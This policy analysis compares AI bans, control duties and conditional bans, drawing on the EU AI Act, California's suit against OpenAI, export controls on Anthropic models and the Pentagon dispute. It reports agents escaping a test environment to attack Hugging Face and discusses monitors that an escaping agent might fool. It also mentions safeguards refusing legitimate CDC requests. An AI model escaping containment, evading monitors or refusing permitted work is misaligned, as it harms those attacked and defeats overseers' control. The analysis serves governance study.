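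Control duties also become harder to enforce. They may still bind everyone who runs the downloaded model, but no regulator has a list of who they are.

### Who may change the rule, and how fast

The AI Act's threshold for general-purpose models is a useful precedent, although it triggers duties and not a ban. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend to six. The Commission can also apply the duties to a model below the threshold, and a provider can argue that they should not apply to a model above it.

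The Act's list of banned practices is harder to change. The Commission reviews it every year, but only legislators can amend it. The first review used incident data up to May 2025, and the two new bans took effect 18 months later. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a computation limit would loosen by a factor of about three during a six-month procedure and about 32 over 18 months. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the factors are about 1.7 and 5.

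| Rule | Who may change it | Time | Can a change loosen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP presumption | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Three to six months after adoption | Yes |
| AI Act's banned practices | Parliament and the Council | 18 months in the example above | Yes, by new legislation |
| Schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention | Member states | 27 months from the Salisbury attack to the listing of Novichoks | Yes, but unlisted chemicals remain illegal as weapons |
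| Training limits in the draft agreement | A council that starts with the United States and China | No fixed period | Apparently |
| A law with an expiry date | The legislature | Set in advance | Yes, by doing nothing |

The delay in adding Novichoks to the convention's schedules did little legal harm, because the convention bans chemicals based on their purpose, whether or not they are listed. A purpose-based definition for AI would stay current in the same way.

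Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over changes, so that the agreement can respond quickly. This makes sense when a limit may weaken tenfold in a year. But two governments with large AI industries could then relax the limits for everyone, and the other members would have no vote, even though they had given up their own projects.

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule, but it favours those who want the rule to end. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A legislature could reverse this default for a computation limit by making the limit fall by a factor of three every year unless the regulator intervenes. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the limit would still weaken, but it would take almost two years instead of one to become ten times weaker.

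It could also let a regulator tighten the limit quickly while reserving any loosening for itself. Similarly, the AI Act lets the Commission add uses to its high-risk list, but remove one only if the risk is no longer significant and overall protection does not fall. This approach is sensible for irreversible harm, but it makes mistakes hard to correct. Even OSHA, which was free to change its own rule, took 16 years to give up on a condition for automatic presses that nobody had met.

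### Do control duties age better?

Supporters of control duties say these duties survive technical change because they are defined by a relation between people and a system rather than by a technology. There is good evidence for this, since Britain's 1974 safety law already covered industrial robots when they arrived, and the EU's trading rules already covered AI.

But other control duties have aged badly. The 1971 US press standard required a person to start each stroke, which ruled out a system that OSHA later judged safer. The AI Act attaches its oversight duties to a list of uses, so they probably don't cover payment agents. Some bans, meanwhile, are as neutral about technology as any duty. The ban on chemical weapons covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, and employers may not use any kind of AI to infer their staff's emotions. In weapons law, under the experts' reading of "is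 capable of", their description of an autonomous weapon would also cover future designs. Broad wording makes a rule last on paper, and both duties and bans can be worded broadly.

Whether a duty keeps its practical effect depends on the standard it sets. If the law requires loan officers to catch 90% of planted errors, a lender whose software starts making subtler mistakes must find better officers, slow the software down or stop using it. If the law requires only reasonable oversight, a regulator will probably compare the lender with its competitors, and if their officers catch 60%, that rate will count as reasonable. The standard can fall this way without a vote or a change to any published number, which makes the decline harder to notice than an outdated FLOP limit.

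Better software can leave borrowers better off even if officers catch a smaller share of its mistakes. If software makes mistakes in 5% of cases and officers catch 90% of them, 0.5% of cases end in error. If better software makes mistakes in 0.1% of cases and officers catch only half, 0.05% do. For credit scoring, a legislature might reasonably accept weaker human control in exchange for fewer errors. The argument does not apply to agents like those in the July incident, because a low rate of routine mistakes is weak evidence about whether they will work together against their instructions.

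To stay effective, a control duty needs triggers that do not depend on a regulator noticing the decline. A law could require companies to repeat the planted-error test after every significant update, and a conditional ban could make approval lapse at the same point. The law could also tie the number of agents to the number of reviewers. If each agent acts once a minute and each action takes 30 seconds to review, a company whose six reviewers must check every action could run 12 agents instead of 1,200. Few companies would accept that limit for harmless work such as sorting documents, so it would have to apply only to actions that are hard to undo.

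## How is each kind of rule enforced?

Enforcement depends on how precise a rule is, who can see a breach, and what a court or regulator can order afterwards. These factors often matter more than whether the rule is a ban or a duty. American authorities and companies tried several methods in 2026. California sued OpenAI under general laws, the federal government used export controls to take two models off the market, and Anthropic tried to restrict the military's use of its AI by contract.

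### Rules and standards

A driver can obey a speed limit by looking at the speedometer, but a law against driving "unreasonably fast" leaves the driver to guess what a judge would think. Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the vaguer law a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains the difference by timing. Legislators settle what a rule requires before people act, while courts settle what a standard requires afterwards.

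A rule costs more to write than a standard, because somebody has to study the question in advance, but it costs less to apply, because a standard leaves each firm to work out what it means and each court to decide afresh. Suppose a precise rule on supervising payment agents costs £2 million to write and £1,000 to apply in each case, while a standard of "reasonable supervision" costs £200,000 to write and £10,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper if there are more than 200 cases (£1.8 million ÷ £9,000). If AI changes so fast that the rule needs rewriting every 18 months, it is cheaper only if more than 200 cases arise in that time.

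A ban on superintelligence might produce only one case, so a standard would cost less in legal work. But Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to obey the law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. This matters far more than legal costs if a single breach could be catastrophic, because a court that settles the law's meaning afterwards would be too late to prevent the harm.

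Both bans and control duties can be precise or vague:

| | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | No AI that matches people across "a broad range" of tasks |
| Control duty | Two people must confirm each face match | Oversight must be "effective" |

A vague law can become more precise over time. The US ban on speculative trading by banks did so through a presumption that positions held for less than 60 days were speculative, so banks knew in advance which trades they would have to justify. British courts clarified "reasonably practicable" only after harm had occurred, in a case about a miner's death.

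### From detection to remedy

The table compares how an authority would enforce each form, assuming that it has to prove a breach.

| | Capability ban | Use ban | Control duty | Conditional ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is likely to notice a breach | Inspectors who test the system, or the developer's staff | The victim, or whoever keeps the records | Often nobody, until something goes wrong | The regulator, from its own list of approvals |
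| When the breach begins | When the forbidden system exists | At the first forbidden use | When the system runs without the required control | When the system runs without approval |
| What the authority must prove | What the system can do | What someone did with it | What people could see and do at the time | That approval is missing |
| Who is liable | The developer and anyone who keeps a copy | The user, and sometimes the supplier | Whoever runs the system, or a named manager | Whoever needed the approval |
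| Usual remedy | Destroy or disable the system | Stop the use and pay for the harm | Fix the supervision and pay for the harm | Stop until the regulator approves |

A duty to keep humans in control is the hardest kind of rule to enforce, because a supervised agent and an unsupervised one look the same from outside while they work properly. A legislature can make it easier for prosecutors to win by requiring the defendant to prove it complied, as Britain's safety law does, but someone still has to suspect a breach first.

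Making a company pay for damage works badly for very large harms, because a company can lose no more than it owns. If a firm worth £5 billion runs an agent that does £50 billion of damage, its victims recover at most a tenth, and the firm has no financial reason to prevent the other nine-tenths. A regulator needs the power to stop a system before it causes harm on that scale.

### California's suit against OpenAI

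On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, neither of which was written for AI:

- Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices;
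- Section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets authorised officials put an end to a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

If the suit succeeds, these laws will work much like a control duty. California alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, deliberately left out safeguards during experiments, and tested the models without proper oversight in an environment they could escape. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed warning signs for weeks and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face reported it. General laws also have no computation threshold, so they can cover incidents that California's SB 53 may miss.

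The complaint's deception claim is that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, but did not follow its own policies. This may be the easier claim to prove, but it depends on a broken promise. A company that had promised less would be harder to sue, so other companies may respond by promising less.

The nuisance claim doesn't depend on promises, but American courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply that state's nuisance law to the marketing of opioid painkillers. OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company is not a harm to the public. California anticipates this argument in its complaint by listing other intrusions, including some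 into foreign government databases of health information. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This argument helps OpenAI somewhat if the court asks what a reasonable developer would have done, since judges often compare a company with its competitors, but it would not help under a duty of result.

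California also had trouble getting evidence. It says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Large US banks have examiners on site all year, and examiners with that kind of access would have had less need to request evidence.

Bonta wants civil penalties, the profits from the practices he objects to, and a court order to change those practices. The maximum penalty under the business law is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If each loss of control is one violation, the maximum for 80 is $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled, which would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion for a million misled users.

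The court order could matter more than the money. If a judge ordered OpenAI to test such agents only on computers with no internet connection, the order would turn a vague duty into a precise rule. But it would bind only OpenAI, and the court may take years to issue it.

### Eighteen days without two models

The federal government acted much faster against Anthropic in June. On 12 June it used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of the company's most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*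 (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns.

The order banned access by one group rather than a capability, since Anthropic could keep the models and its American staff could still use them. All customers lost access because Anthropic apparently could not separate that group from the others in time. If nine in ten customers were American, a company able to check nationality would have lost a tenth of its business instead of all of it. Drafters of a narrow ban therefore need to ask whether companies can tell the forbidden use from the rest.

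Existing powers like these have clear advantages in an emergency. The government needed no new law, did not have to prove in court that the models had harmed anyone, and could reverse the decision within weeks. But the order hurt customers who had done nothing wrong and had little warning. An order about access also does not address the danger a model poses inside the laboratory. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face a month later, which began in OpenAI's own tests.

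### Twenty years in prison

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose much heavier penalties than the EU AI Act, whose fines reach 7% of a large company's turnover. People who violate or try to circumvent the bill's bans and pauses would face up to 20 years in prison. Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, compare these prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the state dissolves them.

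A penalty's deterrent effect depends on its size and its likelihood. A company worth $500 billion that expects a forbidden system to double its value stands to gain $500 billion if it gets away with the offence and to lose $500 billion if a court dissolves it. If the company cares only about money, the threat of dissolution deters it only when the chance of conviction is above 50%. Prison can deter at much lower odds because executives cannot shift a prison sentence to shareholders.

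A vague offence makes conviction less likely. American courts tend to read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and they can strike down a law that doesn't give people fair warning of what it forbids. One of the bill's two definitions of superintelligence probably already covers the strongest models if read literally. A judge who had to impose 20 years in prison would have good reason to read it narrowly, so harsher penalties could reduce what the ban covers.

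A vague ban on superintelligence would also burden cautious laboratories more than reckless ones, because cautious laboratories would give up some harmless work to stay well within the limit, while reckless ones would assume that their own models didn't count. An engineer who found that a model had exceeded the limit might risk prison by reporting it. Competition authorities deal with a similar problem by not punishing the first cartel member to confess, and the ban would need a similar protection.

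The comparison with nuclear weapons better supports severe penalties when a prosecutor can measure the offence. A jury could use a company's computer logs to convict it of exceeding a published training limit, without deciding whether a machine matches human intelligence. Prosecutors could enforce the bill's pause on advanced AI this way if the full text defines "advanced" with a number.

### A use ban in a contract

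Companies can also write use bans into their contracts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the terms for military work always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had almost no means of enforcing these bans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It could not block a forbidden use or see directly how the military used the model. The government version of Claude included a monitor that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not intervene.

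The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful use and sometimes stop it. They can also hinder legitimate users. In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

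The department's own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is a control duty. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If the defence secretary changes the directive, he must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days and explain why, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The dispute over weapons was therefore partly about whether a ban written by Anthropic should apply in addition to a duty that the department can rewrite.

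Anthropic rejected an ultimatum to accept the new terms by 27 February 2026. That day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that can exclude it from defence contracts. In an April order reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a federal appeals court called Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses the "impetus" for the label.

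The department relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results:

- In California, a federal judge ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and had no good evidence that the company would sabotage its model. The department remained free to end its contracts.
- In Washington, the appeals court upheld the label under the other statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing tasks that the department considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

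On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems.

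Under the majority's reasoning, a supplier that cannot enforce a contract term must either trust the customer or build the restriction into its software. If it builds the restriction in, a military customer may fear that the system will refuse an order during an operation. Anthropic's bargaining position was also weak, since Hegseth told the company that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. Unlike a contractual ban, which covers one supplier's product, a statute could bind every supplier and the department.

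### Rules without a court

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between governments only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, either in advance or for that case. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, after Nicaragua had sued it for supporting rebels. When the court ruled for Nicaragua anyway, the United States vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that called for compliance. China and Russia have not given general acceptance either.

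The lack of a court weakens vague rules more than precise ones. Judges settle what a vague rule requires by deciding cases, so without judges each government decides what its own duty requires. No court is likely to rule, for example, that Russia's or Türkiye's view of human control over autonomous weapons is wrong. But if a ban limits the number of chips in a data centre and inspectors find ten times that number, other governments can agree that there was a breach and impose sanctions without a court ruling.

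Even then, if joint findings require consensus, a state accused of a breach can block any finding against it. The landmine treaty avoids this problem by deciding on inspections by majority vote, but MIRI's draft agreement on superintelligence has vetoes instead.

When a state seriously breaks a treaty, the others can often respond by suspending their own obligations. This is a real threat under a ban on large training runs, because the offender's rivals could start training again. But carrying it out would produce more of the systems the treaty was supposed to prevent. The threat is even less suitable for enforcing duties to keep humans in control in war. If one army let its drones find and attack targets without supervision, an enemy that did the same would only put more civilians at risk, and the law of treaties does not let states suspend humanitarian rules that protect people.

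A state that expects to be punished can also withdraw from the treaty. It has more reason to leave a strict ban than a loosely worded duty, as with landmines.

Powerful states can act alone instead. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements and to use export controls to stop superintelligence anywhere in the world. A state can impose export controls without a court or a consensus, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. But the controls work only against countries that depend on American technology, and smugglers already get around them.

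## Can a rule ban whatever cannot be controlled?

A conditional ban forbids an AI system until someone has shown that people can control it. It appeals to people who fear uncontrollable AI but want to keep useful AI. Several American proposals from late 2026 use this design or a similar one. Whether it works depends on how much evidence the law demands and who judges that evidence.

### Approval, evaluators and growth limits

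*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest conditional ban, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would require models to meet safety standards set by the government.

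Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft of its own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

| Proposal | Condition for release | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Meeting government standards; the commerce secretary can block release | Government evaluators inside the company |
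| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal standards; the government can block dangerous models | Independent verification organisations |
| Anthropic's draft | None, unless the government shows a severe and imminent risk | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay |

The idea of banning what cannot be controlled is older than these bills. A 2025 Senate bill would have kept advanced AI systems out of interstate and foreign commerce until they met safety criteria (Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025)). By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would impose a plain control duty, requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)).

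A requirement for approval and a power to block differ most when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose it can assess ten models a year and companies finish 25. The other 15 must wait if release requires approval, but go on sale unexamined if the government only has a power to block.

The SAFE AI draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require a company to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. This could help evaluators keep up. If they need three months to test each model and the company produces a better one every month, they will finish testing only four of the twelve models made that year.

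A limit on inputs is easier to obey than a limit on capabilities, but better training methods would let developers build more capable systems within it, as they do under a fixed FLOP limit.

CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost at once, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem.

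The evaluators would test models before a company's own staff used them, as well as before release. This is better than testing only before release, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a conditional ban also needs rules on how developers contain models that are not yet approved.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use and setting. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to write them since the 1990s. OpenAI adopted safety cases in November 2026, in its statement *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and before release. This requirement is a conditional ban that the company imposes on itself and can change.

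For a research agent, the main claim might be that staff can stop the agent before it damages any computer outside the company. Three supporting claims could each have their own evidence:

- The agent cannot reach the internet, because specialists tried to break out and failed.
- If it does get out, monitors will notice, because they caught most staged escapes.
- Staff can then halt it quickly, because timed halts succeeded.

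Suppose containment fails in one escape attempt in 100 and the monitors miss one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, one attempt in 1,000 ends in an unnoticed escape. If an agent clever enough to escape can always fool the monitors too, one attempt in 100 does. A reviewer should concentrate on the assumption of independence, because repeating the separate tests would not show whether it is false.

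The main weakness of a safety case is that its author usually wants to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. He also criticised the company that was supposed to check the safety case independently.

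### When no evidence is enough

A conditional ban becomes a full ban if nobody can meet the condition, as happened with the American power presses that no outside body would validate. An AI law could do the same if it required proof that a system will never escape control, because no number of successful tests can prove that.

It is hard to show that an agent's failure rate is very low. To establish with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than one task in a million, a tester needs about 3 million tasks without a failure. If each task takes an hour, 1,000 copies of the agent could finish them in about four months, so running that many tests is possible. The harder problem is that the agent may behave differently outside the tests.

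Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that there is no technical way in sight to control an AI more intelligent than people. If he is right, an honest assessor would refuse every application to build superintelligence, and a conditional ban would have the same effect as a full one until researchers found a way to control it.

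That is acceptable if the legislature intends it. The 2025 statement on superintelligence, which Browne signed, has this structure. But its condition of scientific consensus is a poor legal test, because a fairly small group of dissenting scientists could keep the ban in place indefinitely. The condition would also be far too strict for a bank's payment agent, whose worst failure is expensive but limited.

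### When any paperwork is enough

A rule can also fail in the opposite way, by setting a condition that every system meets. This can happen if the threshold for refusal is too high. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

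In the July attack on Hugging Face, models evaded control but killed nobody. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would probably have had to predict a billion dollars of damage before it could act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible. A high threshold does protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it puts the burden of proof back on the government.

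Letting a company pay its own evaluator can also weaken a condition. The draft would allow this as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but a strict evaluator may not be hired again. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published an experiment on this problem in 2013. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers had some auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

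The experiment is a good reason not to let developers choose their assessors, although it has two limits. It changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment, and pollution is easier to measure than control over AI. The White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so the companies will be the auditors' customers.

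A condition can also fail by not covering the dangerous models. The July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and later training. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models took less computation than that.

The existing federal system could be too lenient or too strict. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes it as licensing in practice, under a framework that the Trump administration has not released and whose coverage is unclear. Under an unpublished standard, officials can approve one company's model on weak evidence and refuse another's on the same evidence without outsiders being able to tell.

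### A standard that systems can pass or fail

The amount of proof required should depend on the possible harm. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes government hazard levels for AI, each with its own safeguards, like the levels for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It also proposes independent examiners inside companies.

For the higher levels, a workable standard could have these parts:

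- The developer shows, with 95% confidence, that each required control works at a published rate, in tests that the assessor designs and the developer has not seen.
- The developer answers every specific route to serious harm that the assessor identifies.
- The assessor must approve a system that meets both conditions, and must explain with any refusal what further evidence would change the decision.
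- Approval lapses after a significant change to the system.

An assessor who must name the missing evidence cannot refuse every system out of a general unease about AI. Companies also face unseen tests and specific objections, so they cannot pass just by submitting a long document. For superintelligence, the assessor might have to admit that no known evidence would be enough. If so, the legislature should call the rule a ban and set a date to review it.

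The regulator could also test the standard before applying it. It might assess ten systems that experts agree people can control and ten that researchers have trained to deceive their monitors. If all 20 fail, the standard amounts to a full ban, and if all 20 pass, it does not stop even the systems trained to deceive. Sorting all 20 correctly would not be conclusive, since a model that learned to deceive on its own may be harder to catch than one trained to do it.

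The assessor should be a government body, or a private one that the regulator selects and pays from a fee on developers. ARI (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders in September for mandatory, independent audits against government standards. There are only about five leading developers, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that with so few, a government assessor could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Private assessors would need legal protection for honest mistakes, since fear of lawsuits was one reason nobody would validate the presses.

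Government assessors have conflicts of their own. An army that wants to use a model is a poor judge of whether the model is ready, so the assessor should be separate from the agencies that buy AI. The industry group NetChoice also warned that the FRONTIER Act's audits could endanger companies' trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bank examiners already handle confidential records under secrecy rules, so this concern is more a reason to adopt similar rules for AI audits than a reason to reject the audits.

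### An illustrative comparison

A simple model shows when a control duty does better than a ban. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Let *B* be the benefit of an AI activity, *L* the loss if control fails, and *q* the chance of failure under a control duty. The expected value of the duty is *B* − *qL*.

Under a ban, a share *v* of the activity continues unlawfully and fails with probability *r*. The expected value of the ban is *v*(*B* − *rL*). In this example, *B* = 1, *L* = 100, *v* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.05, so unlawful activity is riskier than supervised activity.

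| Chance of failure under the duty | Value of the duty | Value of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.02 | −1 | −0.8 |
| *q* = 0.005 | +0.5 | −0.8 |

The two rules are equally good when *q* is 0.018. The result also depends on enforcement. At *q* = 0.02, the duty becomes the better rule if more than a quarter of the activity continues despite the ban.

A conditional ban can do better than either the duty or the outright ban if the assessor can tell safer systems from riskier ones. Suppose half the systems have a *q* of 0.005 and half have a *q* of 0.035, for an average of 0.02. The safer half are worth +0.5 and the others −2.5. Approving everything yields −1, the same as the duty, and refusing everything yields −0.8, the same as the ban. A perfect assessor approves only the safer half, which yields −0.15. The result is still negative because a fifth of the refused activity continues unlawfully.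 An assessor who wrongly refuses one in five of the safer systems and wrongly approves one in five of the others yields −0.45.

The model leaves out irreversible loss, among many other things. If a disaster is so bad that no benefit could make up for it, only the chance of disaster matters. That chance is *q* under the duty and *v* × *r*, or 0.01, under the ban. Compared with the duty, the ban halves the risk when *q* is 0.02 but doubles it when *q* is 0.005.

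The model also covers only one round. At *q* = 0.005, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent rounds is about 39%, and a permanent disaster would destroy the benefits of every later round. The model leaves out the cost of enforcement, the possibility that people learn to control AI better, and the possibility that the people harmed are not the ones who benefit.

Nobody knows *q* for the most advanced systems, and this is the greatest difficulty. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would escape control half the time, whoever builds it, would set both *q* and *r* at 0.5. The duty is then worth −49 and the ban −9.8. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about *q*, and no existing test can settle its value.

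### The case for prohibition now

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, which drafted the UK bill on superintelligence. He argues that evaluations and export controls do not address the main danger. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) points out that AI capabilities are growing much faster than anyone's understanding of the models. It cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside the models. Even if one scientist worked out how to control a superintelligence, nothing would make a rival company use the method.

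Miotti's (2026) argument about timing in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* is stronger. Inspectors could monitor chip companies and large data centres now, but within a few years better algorithms and chips may let small groups build dangerous systems that nobody can monitor. A government that waits for conclusive evidence may get it too late to enforce a ban. Miotti therefore urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

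A critic can correctly reply that if monitoring will soon be impossible, a ban only delays superintelligence. But a delay is valuable if researchers use it to learn how to control AI, so the ban would need to allow that research. Miotti's point about rival companies supports binding law of any kind, including a conditional ban.

Browne compares AI to the first nuclear test. Some scientists had feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extremely unlikely. He argues that AI scientists have found no such reassurance. The comparison is a good argument for making developers produce evidence first, as a conditional ban does, but it does not show that the evidence can never exist.

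Both men claim that no country has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. That may be true, but a government that believed its own scientists would keep control would have a strong interest in being first. A treaty therefore depends on governments agreeing about the risk. Browne also overlooks secret projects when he calls prohibition a "sure-shot" way to keep humans in control.

### The case for flexible control

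Governments and companies that prefer control duties argue that detailed rules go out of date too quickly. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, says that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", according to Capitol Releases. He wants independent verifiers to compete and be accountable for real-world outcomes.

The best argument for this view is that regulators learn from systems in use. A bank that runs a supervised payment agent produces records of the agent's mistakes, which regulators would not get if the agent were banned. Flexible duties also let a regulator tighten control over one dangerous function without banning a product that millions of people use safely.

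The argument is convincing where failures are frequent and limited, but much weaker for a catastrophe that could happen once. A careless verifier can go years without a disaster by luck, so customers cannot tell it from a careful one. Competition may then reward the verifier that approves the most models. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies competed for the business of the banks whose securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

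A legislature can combine the two approaches. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that included both a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. But *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (Bureau of AI) argues that officials must know before an emergency what evidence justifies a shutdown, who can order it and whether the procedure works.

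### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject the choice between preparing for superintelligence and keeping things as they are. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

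Resilience, such as working backups in hospitals and banks' ability to reverse stolen payments, reduces the loss when control fails. In the illustrative model, halving the loss *L* to 50 raises the value of the duty at *q* = 0.02 from −1 to 0 and that of the ban from −0.8 to −0.3, so the duty becomes the better rule even though supervision has not improved. Resilience also helps against people who ignore the law, which neither a ban nor a duty does.

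Miotti and Browne could reply that no backup protects people from a system able to defeat every government. They could add that hacking agents can attack organisations that have not adopted AI, so slow institutions may delay the benefits of AI more than the attacks. This is a strong argument against relying on resilience alone, but resilience is still worth building because backups and reversible payments would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived.
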